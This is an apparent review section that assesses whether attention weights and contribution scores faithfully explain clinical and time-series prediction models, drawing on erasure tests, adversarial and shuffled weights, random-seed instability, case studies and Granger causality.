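To find out what one particular model relies on, one has to keep that model and accept the risk of strange inputs. Two measures are common, and Zheng and colleagues' test of IB-Forecast combined versions of both. If f(x) is the predicted probability for a record x, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top-ranked inputs)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top-ranked inputs alone)

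High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate a good ranking. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 80%. If the prediction falls to 30% without the top-ranked readings, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If it falls to 70% with only those readings, sufficiency is 0.1. Joshi and Hauskrecht's erasure test deleted attention weights but left the readings in place, so it measured neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency.

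Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used both measures on three kinds of model trained on MIMIC-IV. StageNet is recurrent, StageAttn adds an attention layer to StageNet, and the third is a transformer. Each model predicted deaths, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers combined the measures as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the example, and counted how often each explanation method beat each of the others.

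The method that won most often uses attention, but it doesn't simply read the weights. It multiplies each weight by a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that weight changed. For a model that adds up weighted items, s = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ + b, the gradient with respect to αⱼ is uⱼ, so the result is

αⱼ · ∂s/∂αⱼ = αⱼuⱼ

The product of an item's weight and its gradient is the item's own term in the sum. In the three-hour example near the beginning, gradient weighting would rank the second hour above the first, even though the first hour has the larger weight. In RETAIN, the product for a visit exactly equals the sum of its contribution scores, so those scores already include this correction. In larger models with several layers and heads, the gradient also reflects all the computation between the attention layer and the output, and the method has to combine many attention maps.

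Gradient-weighted attention beat a random ranking in all six combinations of a task and a model with attention layers. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six, which is weak evidence that it is better, since two equally good methods would give a result of four or more wins about a third of the time by chance. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues attribute its poor result for the transformer on length of stay to bad training, as that model was right only 24% of the time, while the other two were right 58% of the time.

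Explanation methods applied from outside the model don't always do better than attention. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences in activation back through the network, did worse than a random ranking in three of nine combinations, all of them with attention layers. To explain all 137,778 predictions of death, the popular methods LIME and SHAP needed an estimated 64 hours and 300 hours, respectively.

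Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly". They did not test raw weights, so their result doesn't support using those weights alone to measure importance. Adding the attention layer to StageNet reduced its accuracy only slightly when predicting deaths or length of stay, which makes the approach practical for recurrent models. The weights in StageAttn still multiply hidden states, so the gradient accounts for how the model uses each state but doesn't separate the earlier readings mixed into it.

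*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026) compares raw and gradient-weighted attention in transformers that recommend films or videos. On its faithfulness scale, values near −1 are good and positive values mean the ranking is misleading. Raw attention scored between −0.944 and +0.930, depending on the model and data. Gradient weighting scored better in every setting, but reached only −0.308 for one model on long histories.

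### Raw attention weights in recent time-series tests

Three studies from the second half of 2026 include raw attention as a baseline on time series. None took the attention weights from an LSTM or similar recurrent network, so their results are only indirect evidence about RETAIN and IMV-LSTM.

To keep the inputs realistic without retraining the models, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, replaced each deleted reading with the same patient's nearest other reading of that variable. The table shows the average change in the prediction as they replaced growing shares of the top-ranked readings, over three tasks on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. HyMaTE combines a transformer with Mamba, a newer kind of sequence layer, and the other models are transformers.

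| Model | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| The same, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Attention beat a random ranking every time but matched integrated gradients only on HyMaTE. How the two methods compare also depends on the data. When Yeo and colleagues trained the discrete transformer to predict deaths in MIMIC-III and applied it to later patients from MIMIC-IV, attention scored 0.097 and integrated gradients 0.045.

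Realistic replacements can hide a variable's influence. If a patient's lactate stays at a dangerous level all day, replacing one reading with its neighbour barely changes the prediction, even if the model relies heavily on lactate. The test is therefore best at detecting the influence of readings that differ from those around them.

Attention did much worse in Li, Ravikiran and Gautam's *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts by MOMENT, a large pretrained model. They ranked the last 128 time steps and replaced selected steps with the series' average. A ranking passed for a future step if replacing its top time steps had a large enough effect, and clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked ones. Attention passed for 13 to 22% of future steps on three datasets, about the same as a random ranking (14 to 17%), and for 54% on the fourth, a weather dataset. Integrated gradients passed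 for 49 to 84%.

They also report how far forecasts moved as they removed more and more of the top-ranked steps, and the gap between that figure and the one for bottom-ranked steps. The middle column here shows the figure for bottom-ranked steps, calculated by subtracting the gap from the top-ranked figure.

| Dataset | Top-ranked by attention | Bottom-ranked by attention | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
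| Transformer station (ETTh1) | 0.229 | 0.316 | 0.115 |
| Exchange rates | 0.122 | 0.212 | 0.056 |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| Weather | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |

On three of the four datasets, removing the steps with the least attention hurt predictions more than removing those with the most. Removing either group still did more damage than removing random steps. This would make sense if neighbouring steps get similar attention, because removing either end of the ranking would then cut out a continuous stretch, while random removal leaves gaps that the model can bridge. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation, but removing a rectangle from an image differs from removing scattered pixels in the same way. Comparing the steps with the most attention only with random steps would have made attention look informative here.

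In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predicted how many cycles, each equivalent to one flight, a jet engine has left before it fails. Setting the top 20% of sensor readings to zero changed the prediction by 12.6 cycles when they ranked the readings by attention, and by about 35 when they used integrated gradients or occlusion. The attention ranking came from a transformer and the other two from an LSTM, so the difference may arise because the LSTM reacts more strongly to missing data.

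The attention map also couldn't distinguish between sensors, because Nguyen and colleagues gave every sensor at a time step the same score. Its top 20% was therefore all the sensors in six of the 30 cycles, whereas the other methods could give the most influential sensors at each time step higher scores. IMV-LSTM's variable attention and RETAIN's contribution scores do distinguish between variables.

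In the same study, a small amount of noise in the sensor readings left all three rankings almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For two LSTMs trained from different random starts, the integrated-gradients rankings had a correlation of only 0.63, and the occlusion rankings 0.56.

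## Changing the attention weights and retraining the model

Deleting a reading changes a network's hidden states as well as its attention weights. To test the attention weights alone, researchers change them in the trained network, keep the input the same and check whether the prediction changes. They also retrain the network to see whether it produces similar attention weights.

Most of these experiments used LSTMs that read text and put one attention weight on the hidden state at each word. Each word corresponds to a time step, so the results apply most directly to IMV-LSTM's temporal attention, which also weights hidden states. RETAIN's α weights avoid part of the problem because they multiply embeddings that each describe a single visit. In two medical tasks, the network reads a discharge summary from MIMIC-III, which averages about 2,000 words, and predicts either whether the patient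 has diabetes or whether the patient's anaemia is acute or chronic.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed only weakly with gradients, but gradients are an uncertain measure of importance because in an LSTM they can miss early inputs that the model uses. In their other, more direct comparison, they deleted one word at a time, reran the whole network and recorded how much the output changed.

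Kendall's τ between these leave-one-out effects and the attention weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the task. It was 0.38 for patients with diabetes, 0.44 for those without, and 0.42 and 0.44 for the two kinds of anaemia. A τ of 0.44 means that the word with more attention also had more influence in 72% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processed each word separately, τ was about 0.375 higher on average, so the recurrent layer seems to cause much of the disagreement.

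Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this may lower their correlations, but note that the same noise should also affect the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects, which was still higher by more than 0.2 on average.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) instead used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the largest scores. For classifying news as baseball or hockey, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.72, while Jain and Wallace's τ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. For diabetes, Pearson's correlation was 0.65. The two studies used slightly different LSTMs, but the gap suggests that attention identifies the few most important words much better than it ranks the rest. That may be enough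 for a doctor who only needs to know which hours of a record to check.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. For one film review with a 1% predicted chance of being positive, the median change was 0.6 percentage points. In many texts, shuffling made little difference even though one word had a very large weight.

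They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but keep the predicted class probabilities within 0.01 of the original ones. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a JSD close to 0.69. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that a heat map is misleading if a very different one fits the prediction equally well.

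Patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions for them a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that kept the prediction the same. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the prediction changes when those words lose attention weight. A monitoring record with one decisive event might behave similarly.

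Finding adversarial weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because arithmetic often guarantees that they exist. Suppose a RETAIN model would output 4, 2 or 0, before the bias is added, if it gave all its attention to the first, second or third visit, respectively. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 then give 2, as do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The many weights in a long record have to satisfy only two equations, one requiring them to sum to one and the other requiring them to give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, make a similar point about film reviews, where, on average, 179 weights combine into a single number.

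The search has even more freedom to change the weights when the tolerance applies to probabilities. If the output before σ rises from 4.6 to 6.9, the probability rises only from 99.0% to 99.9%, which is within the tolerance. IMV-LSTM's forecasts don't level off like this, but if the pollution forecasts from its variables are all nearly the same, changing the mixture weights will barely affect the combined forecast.

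### Zeroing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran only the layers after the attention. This tests whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, a lower standard than ranking the original words. The networks classified questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

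The first tests used recurrent networks that attended to sentences. In 8 to 12% of texts, zeroing the largest weight changed the predicted class and zeroing a random one did not. The reverse happened in about 1 to 3% of texts, and in 84 to 90% neither changed the class. So the largest weight tends to matter more than a random one, but zeroing it seldom changes the predicted class, even though the average text had only 4 to 16 sentences.

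Next they zeroed the attention weights one after another, from the largest down, until the predicted class changed. If a ranking puts the most important weights first, this should take few removals. Ranking by attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order. But in every network with a layer that mixed context into the hidden states, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight took fewer removals than ranking by attention weight in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.

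Multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better still. The same idea did best in Fan and colleagues' clinical tests. RETAIN's contribution scores already include it, so these results favour those scores over RETAIN's α weights.

For a model that adds up weighted items, s = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ, the reason is easy to see. Zeroing the weight of item i and rescaling the rest changes the output by

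αᵢ(s − uᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

If the output is 2, removing a visit with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 2.1 lowers it by only 0.15, while removing one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of −4 raises it by 0.67. A visit can have most of the attention and still make little difference if its value is close to the weighted average.

Serrano and Smith also varied how much context entered each hidden state. Recurrent networks that attended to individual words often kept their prediction until a large share of the attention weights had been removed. Networks that combined each word only with its near neighbours changed their predictions much sooner, and networks that did not mix words at all changed theirs soonest. In the networks without mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent layer spreads the evidence from a few words over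 many hidden states, so no single state is essential.

Removing the recurrent layer reduced accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. RETAIN's design may avoid some of this trade-off, but Serrano and Smith did not test it. IMV-LSTM's temporal attention is more like the attention in their recurrent networks, although each of its hidden states corresponds to one variable.

Joshi and Hauskrecht applied the same kind of test to CVTA, their non-recurrent clinical model, and the effect varied widely between variables, which their average result doesn't show. Zeroing the three largest weights multiplied the squared error by 131 for blood oxygen saturation and by 47 for sodium, but only by 1.6 for glucose and 1.4 for the liver enzyme ALT. Attention may matter less for glucose and ALT because their forecasts depend mostly on the latest value, which enters the forecast unweighted.

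*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the early experiments and concludes that raw attention weights are not enough evidence of causal importance. The conclusion is fair, but the review overstates one result. According to the review, Serrano and Smith found that removing low-attention words sometimes caused catastrophic failures. They zeroed weights on hidden states rather than deleting words, and in their sentence-level tests, zeroing a random weight rarely mattered when zeroing the largest one did not.

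### Uniform weights and trained adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had not shown that a trained network would ever produce the adversarial weights. The search had adjusted the weights directly, without retraining the layers that compute them, and had found a separate set for each text.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether each task needed attention at all, by training networks with equal weights on all hidden states. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. The paper dropped those tasks, arguing that weights a network doesn't need can't be expected to explain it. A similar test would be useful for RETAIN and IMV-LSTM before anyone interprets their weights.

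For the other tasks, they trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. Its loss for each text was

TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

TVD is the difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. The table gives F1 scores for the original networks, the networks with uniform weights, and the most accurate adversaries whose weights differed from the original weights by a JSD of at least 0.4.

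| Task | Original | Uniform weights | Trained adversary | JSD of the adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

Jain and Wallace were therefore right, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge, that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions. On IMDB, the adversary's F1 score was still 0.905 at a JSD of 0.615. But the text-by-text search had exaggerated how far the weights could move without making predictions less accurate. On the diabetes data, the adversary's F1 score fell to 0.690 when its JSD rose to 0.646.

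Two equally accurate networks can produce very different heat maps, so high accuracy doesn't show that a heat map is faithful. As Wiegreffe and Pinter put it, attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". Two networks can reach the same predictions in different ways, so the adversary doesn't prove that the original weights are unfaithful.

Their last test is the most relevant to RETAIN. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words with fixed weights taken from elsewhere. Like RETAIN, it can apply weights from a recurrent network to items that contain no context. The table shows its F1 scores.

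| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention contains information about which words matter, whichever model uses it. But the LSTM's advantage could also come from a shortcut like the combinatorial one that Bai and colleagues demonstrated. Its attention layer draws on the whole text, so its weights could encode a prediction in which words they emphasize. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

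### Hidden states that are nearly alike

Mohankumar and colleagues investigated why shuffling the weights often changed so little. They suspected that an LSTM's hidden states are so similar that any weighted average of them comes out much the same.

Suppose three hidden states would give outputs of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 on their own. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a combined output of 1.01, and reversing the order of the weights gives 0.95. If the outputs were 3, 1 and −2 instead, the same reversal would change the combined output from 2.1 to −0.9.

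They measured the resemblance by conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the mean h̄ of all T states:

conicity = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For T states of equal length at right angles to one another, it is 1/√T, which is 0.32 for ten time steps and 0.02 for a 2,000-word summary. A conicity of 0.4 would therefore be striking in a long text but unremarkable in a ten-step window like those Guo and colleagues used for IMV-LSTM.

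The LSTMs' conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. It was 0.61 for diabetes and 0.46 for anaemia, compared with 0.02 for random directions in both tasks. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output little on several datasets, as expected from the explanation.

The weights can still matter when conicity is high. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but if the final layer uses only the second entry, the prediction depends entirely on how the model weights the two states. The shuffling test is therefore better evidence than conicity alone.

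Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that points along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM adds a penalty on conicity to the training loss of an ordinary LSTM. The table shows the penalty's effects on the two medical tasks. The "sufficient words" are a subset of the text, chosen by another network, from which the model could predict almost as accurately as from the whole text.

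| | Diabetes, ordinary | Diabetes, Diversity | Anaemia, ordinary | Anaemia, Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conicity | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.1% |
| Correlation of attention with integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Attention on sufficient words | 74% | 83% | 61% | 74% |
| Sufficient words as a share of the text | 46% | 35% | 19% | 24% |

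On diabetes, the Diversity LSTM put more of its attention on a smaller set of sufficient words than the ordinary LSTM did. On anaemia, the share of attention on sufficient words also rose, but partly because the set was larger. Zeroing the largest weights generally changed the Diversity LSTM's predictions sooner, and shuffling the weights had a larger effect. In Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Mohankumar and colleagues also showed people both models' heat maps on four tasks. People preferred the Diversity LSTM's on all four, which is evidence that its weights are plausible.

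The penalty makes the weights matter more to the output, but it doesn't stop a hidden state from containing information about earlier words. Hidden states that each mix information from several words can still point in different directions. On a task with pairs of sentences, the correlation between the weights and integrated gradients fell from 0.38 to 0.26. Accuracy on one question-answering task also fell, from 63.1% to 58.2%.

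Hourly vital signs often change slowly, so an LSTM's hidden states may be even more similar in monitoring data than in text. IMV-LSTM's temporal attention could have the same problem if each variable's hidden states are similar across time steps. In RETAIN, two visits with the same codes have identical embeddings, so swapping their α weights will change little if their β vectors are also similar. This is less worrying because both visits contribute the same codes to the final sum.

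More recent theory gives some support to attention without recurrence. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyses a simple model with one attention layer and proves that a single training step moves each word's embedding in proportion to the word's average signed frequency, a measure of how much more often it occurs with one label than with the other. Attention trained on these embeddings then selects the important words, meaning those associated with the label in the data. This sense of importance is closer to predictive usefulness than to influence on a given prediction. The proof doesn't cover the recurrent networks that compute RETAIN's weights.

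### Different random seeds

Retraining a network with a different random seed can produce different attention weights and equally good performance, even without an adversary designed to change the weights. The seed sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional networks and LSTMs with ten seeds each. On average, 40 to 60% of the inputs an explanation marked as most important differed between seeds. Attention was especially unstable on the diabetes task, although the standard deviation of the LSTM's accuracy there was only 1.4 percentage points. *SEAT* (2022) also found that ordinary attention varied with the seed, on film reviews and a dataset of hate speech.

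This seems to conflict with Jain and Wallace's finding that diabetes was the task where attention behaved best. Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison of eight random seeds helps reconcile the results. The weights varied widely across seeds for patients without diabetes, who make up about four fifths of the data, while Jain and Wallace's good results were for patients with the disease. A summary with no sign of diabetes may give the network nothing particular to attend to, but softmax still makes the weights sum to one. If the same happens in intensive-care models, heat maps for uneventful stays are the least trustworthy.

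Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation by averaging the network's parameters, not its attention weights, over all the training steps so far. After each pass through the data, training restarts from the average. For the diabetes LSTM, this cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 1.4 to 0.6 points and left the mean at 87.7%. The convolutional network became more stable too, but its mean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. Attention also became more consistent between seeds. This method produces a single network to deploy, whereas Haab and colleagues' method of averaging attention over several networks requires all of them.

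Gradient scores and LIME also varied between seeds, so the instability isn't specific to attention. Some of it probably comes from the networks themselves. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) found that retraining the same model on the same health records could change individual patients' results significantly while overall accuracy stayed stable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared LSTMs that predicted acute kidney injury and differed only in their seeds. When the researchers altered the time of day and the laboratory tests in the records, each network changed its decision for a largely different set of cases.

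Attention weights that change when the model is retrained are a poor guide to what matters in the data, but they may still describe each trained network correctly. Testing this would require removing the inputs that each network ranks highest and comparing the effect on its predictions with the effect of removing the inputs that the other network ranks highest. If removing a network's own top-ranked inputs has no greater effect, the differences between the two sets of weights are probably noise.

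None of these seed experiments included RETAIN, IMV-LSTM or the Temporal Fusion Transformer. The closest evidence for time series comes from Barić and colleagues' synthetic data, where the convolutional network TCDF identified different series as the driver in different runs. RETAIN's design does not guarantee that two training runs will produce the same α, β and embeddings.

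## Case studies, expert judgement and claims about causes in the world

The papers that introduced RETAIN and IMV-LSTM supported their importance scores largely by showing that the scores fit what doctors and scientists already believe. Such agreement shows that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to how the model makes its predictions. Some papers also treat the scores as evidence of what causes or prevents an illness.

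### One heart-failure patient

Choi and colleagues illustrated RETAIN with one heart-failure patient from their test set. The patient had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, heart-valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally heart failure. The codes for the skin problems contributed little to the predicted risk and the cardiac codes contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect.

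The predicted risk was 0.2474, about twice the study's average of roughly 12%. That average was high because the researchers matched each heart failure case with up to ten controls. The 3,884 cases were only 1.5% of everyone in the records, so the prediction is not the patient's risk outside the study.

The skin codes were also recorded earlier than the cardiac codes, so their low scores could reflect their timing as well as their content. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits so that the cardiac codes came first, those codes still had positive scores, but smaller ones, and the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. They conclude that RETAIN "can correctly digest the sequence information".

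The fall shows that order affects the output, which it can't do in a logistic regression on code counts. But the 9.0% can't be checked, because the reversed patient doesn't exist. The fall is also arguably too large. Heart-valve disease and narrowed arteries seldom go away, so a doctor might not accept that having them earlier cuts the risk by almost two thirds.

### From a lower prediction to a claim about treatment

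In the third version of the record, Choi and colleagues added two kinds of drug for an irregular heartbeat, antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, from day 219 onwards. The predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165, and they write that this suggests "taking proper medications can help the patient in reducing their HF risk".

This experiment is not evidence that the drugs help, although they may well do so. It changed only the patient's record. RETAIN learned how often heart failure followed in people with similar records, so adding a drug code in effect compares the patient with a different group of people. Doctors chose who got the drugs, so the two groups may have differed before treatment.

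For example, doctors avoid several antiarrhythmic drugs in patients whose hearts already pump weakly. Suppose 1,000 people have an irregular heartbeat, and the risk of heart failure is 40% for those whose hearts pump weakly and 10% for the rest. Suppose also that one of these drugs has no effect.

| | Weak heart | Strong heart | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes the drug | 100 people | 400 people | 16% |
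| Doctor does not prescribe it | 400 people | 100 people | 34% |

A network that is given the prescriptions but not how well the heart pumps should accurately predict a risk of 16% for people on the drug and 34% for the others. The drug code lowers the predicted risk, so an explanation that shows this effect is faithful to the network. But giving the drug to more people would not prevent any cases. RETAIN's data also contained codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures but no measurements of how well the heart pumped.

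The bias can also make a treatment look harmful. Kwon and colleagues averaged RetainEX's contribution scores over their Korean heart-failure patients and found high scores for drugs that treat or prevent heart disease, including bisoprolol, carvedilol, aspirin and atorvastatin. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people who already have heart trouble or are likely to develop it, so the drug codes mark patients at high risk. Applying the RETAIN paper's reasoning to these scores would lead to the false conclusion that bisoprolol causes heart failure.

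Kwon and colleagues write only that the model can identify factors "strongly associated" with heart failure, which is a fair description. But they took high scores for heart drugs as evidence that the model agrees with medical knowledge, and Choi and colleagues had interpreted negative scores for heart drugs the same way. If both positive and negative scores count as agreement, then agreement is very little evidence that the scores are right.

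### A reference for every ranking

Guo and colleagues compared IMV-LSTM's rankings with published research. On the Beijing data, the important variables included wind speed, air pressure, snow and rain. They cite a study of the city's pollution and add that strong wind brings in dry, fresh air. On the solar-plant data, the top variables included irradiance, cloud cover, wind speed, humidity and temperature. They cite research showing that wind makes the panels more efficient by cooling them, and that humidity makes them less efficient by causing dust to settle on them.

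These comparisons had little chance of failing. The Beijing data have seven weather variables, which allow 35 possible lists of four. The three variables left off the list, dew point, temperature and wind direction, all have well-known links to air pollution. The study that Guo and colleagues cite reports that dew point is related to it. They explain its absence by its correlation with pressure, but the same correlation would have explained the absence of pressure if the model had ranked dew point high and pressure low.

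The dust explanation also fits poorly with the forecast's timescale, because dust builds up on panels over days or weeks, while IMV-LSTM forecasts the next value from the previous 20 time steps. Humidity may well help with such a forecast, but more likely because it goes with cloud and rain. So the cited research supports a link between humidity and solar power, but doesn't support using dust to explain humidity's role in this forecast.

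For the indoor-temperature data, Guo and colleagues cite research on the link between humidity and temperature, which is consistent with their network ranking room humidity first. RETAIN and DA-RNN rank the same variable at or near the bottom. Published research can't settle which of the three rankings correctly reflects how its network makes forecasts, since each network may forecast temperature differently.

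Kwon and colleagues' case study shows how easy it is to find published support for an unexpected result. In it, a fictitious analyst, Jane, explores real patient data. In one group of patients, diseases of the oesophagus score high, and Jane recalls reports of a possible link with heart disease. Another group has high scores for a code from traditional Korean medicine that sorts people into four constitutional types, which studies have also related to heart disease. Bilirubin, a substance measured in blood tests, also scores high, and researchers have studied it as a marker of high blood pressure in the lungs. Some of these links may be real, but a search would probably have found something for almost any common medical code.

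Jane then looks at a patient who developed heart failure but whose predicted risk was only 0.076. She deletes some injuries and the related drugs from the record, moves visits closer together and tells the software to raise the scores of four cardiac codes and blood tests, including hypertension. The risk rises to 0.600, with hypertension as the largest contributor. This demonstrates the editing tool but doesn't test the explanation, since she had told the software to raise hypertension's score.

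In a harder test, experts would write down the ranking they expect before anyone trains the model. One could also mix the model's ranking with random ones and see whether experts can pick it out. Passing either test would show only that the ranking is plausible.

### What clinicians made of the scores

Heo and colleagues measured how closely their models agreed with clinicians. Clinicians marked the entries they considered meaningful in intensive-care records from men and women of different ages, about 132 entries per record. RETAIN selected 75% of the marked entries and left out 68% of the others. Uncertainty-aware attention, their modified version of RETAIN, raised these figures to 87% and 82%.

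How good these figures are depends on how many other entries the comparison included. A record has 155 time steps and 36 signals, or 5,580 cells, about 92% of which are empty. If the comparison covered only the measured values, clinicians had marked about half of RETAIN's selections and two thirds of the modified version's. If it covered every cell, the shares would be about 5% and 10%, and a doctor who followed the highlights would mostly see entries that clinicians thought unimportant.

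Heo and colleagues also reviewed one patient's case with a physician. The patient had just gone on a ventilator, and their score on a scale of consciousness had dropped from 15 to 10. Uncertainty-aware attention gave both changes a large contribution with little uncertainty. RETAIN emphasised blood pressure, which was in the normal range, and Heo and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted.

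If they are right, RETAIN's explanation may have been faithful. When a network overfits to blood pressure, its explanation should show that it relied on blood pressure, and the physician's surprise is then a useful warning about the network. Scoring explanations by their match with clinicians' choices penalises faithful explanations of this kind, and would reward a method that highlighted the ventilator regardless of what the network did.

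The experts who commented on RetainVis, Kwon and colleagues' tool, were less enthusiastic about detailed scores. One pointed out that each contribution score gives a doctor one more thing to check, which could slow a decision instead of helping it. Another found some of the charts unintuitive. Both wanted something simpler to highlight a few places in the record worth discussing, much like the tool's view of attention by visit. Kwon and colleagues had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses.

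Designers therefore have to choose between attention by visit, which is easier to understand, and contribution scores, which the experts found burdensome but which describe the prediction more accurately.

Neither study measured whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Researchers could test this by giving some doctors the prediction alone and others the prediction with its explanation, then comparing their decisions with what happened to the patients. Cases where the model is wrong would be the most informative, because a convincing explanation might lead a doctor to trust a bad prediction.

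### Two intensive-care patients in 2025

RETAIN's original data had a few dozen visits per patient. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, tried RETAIN on much denser data, with 231 variables recorded every five minutes for a week. The task was to predict, at each step, whether a patient's circulation would fail within the next 12 hours. They compared maps from 14 explanation methods for two patients, each with more than one period of circulatory failure.

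RETAIN's maps changed smoothly over time, which Yadav and Subbian consider a strength. Several gradient methods gave quite different maps for predictions five minutes apart and put nearly all the importance on the latest reading. But RETAIN's scores covered only a narrow range, so it was hard to tell one variable from another. After a failure began, nearly all the variables had high scores, so a doctor couldn't tell from the map which ones had given early warning.

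They describe this last pattern as a violation of causal constraints, which seems too strong. These patients went into failure more than once, and readings taken after the first episode may legitimately help predict the next. The better objection is that the score doesn't discriminate, because it is high for nearly everything.

RETAIN's maps may be uninformative partly because the model was used on data it wasn't designed for. Yadav and Subbian note that RETAIN was built for separate visits, not continuous monitoring. A week of five-minute readings has 2,016 time steps, so the average α is 0.0005. RETAIN also explains only its own predictions, while most of the other maps describe a transformer called CrossFormer. Yadav and Subbian report an AUC of 0.972 for CrossFormer but no measure of RETAIN's accuracy, so the uninformative maps could come from a network that never learned the task.

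Yadav and Subbian recommend Dynamask and a similar method, ExtremalMask, whose maps were smooth, with values that rose as a failure approached. But Dynamask is trained to produce smooth maps. Even if a patient's condition changes gradually, a network's prediction may jump when one laboratory result arrives, and a faithful map should show that jump. Yadav and Subbian judged all the maps by eye. They present their work as help for people debugging models, not for doctors at the bedside, and leave tests with clinicians to future research.

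### Granger causality

For time series there is a weaker notion of cause that seems a better match for attention. The economist Clive Granger defined it in 1969: X Granger-causes Y if one can forecast Y better from the histories of both series than from Y's own history alone. In terms of forecast errors,

error(Y's past) > error(Y's past and X's past)

A network trained to forecast Y will use whatever lowers its error, but a large attention weight on X does not necessarily mean that X's past was needed, so it is not reliable evidence of Granger causality. Some of these networks, such as TCDF, were designed to discover causes, but the drivers TCDF identified varied between training runs on the same synthetic data.

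A variable's attention weight doesn't reliably show whether it Granger-causes the target. Granger causality compares forecasts made with and without the variable, while an attention weight comes from a single network that already has it. In the logistic-map data that settled at a constant, each series' own past was enough for a perfect forecast, yet IMV-LSTM still put weight on other series. If dew point and pressure carry the same information, both Granger-cause pollution, but the network may put all its weight on pressure. A more direct test is to train the network with and without the variable and compare the errors, which doesn't require attention weights.

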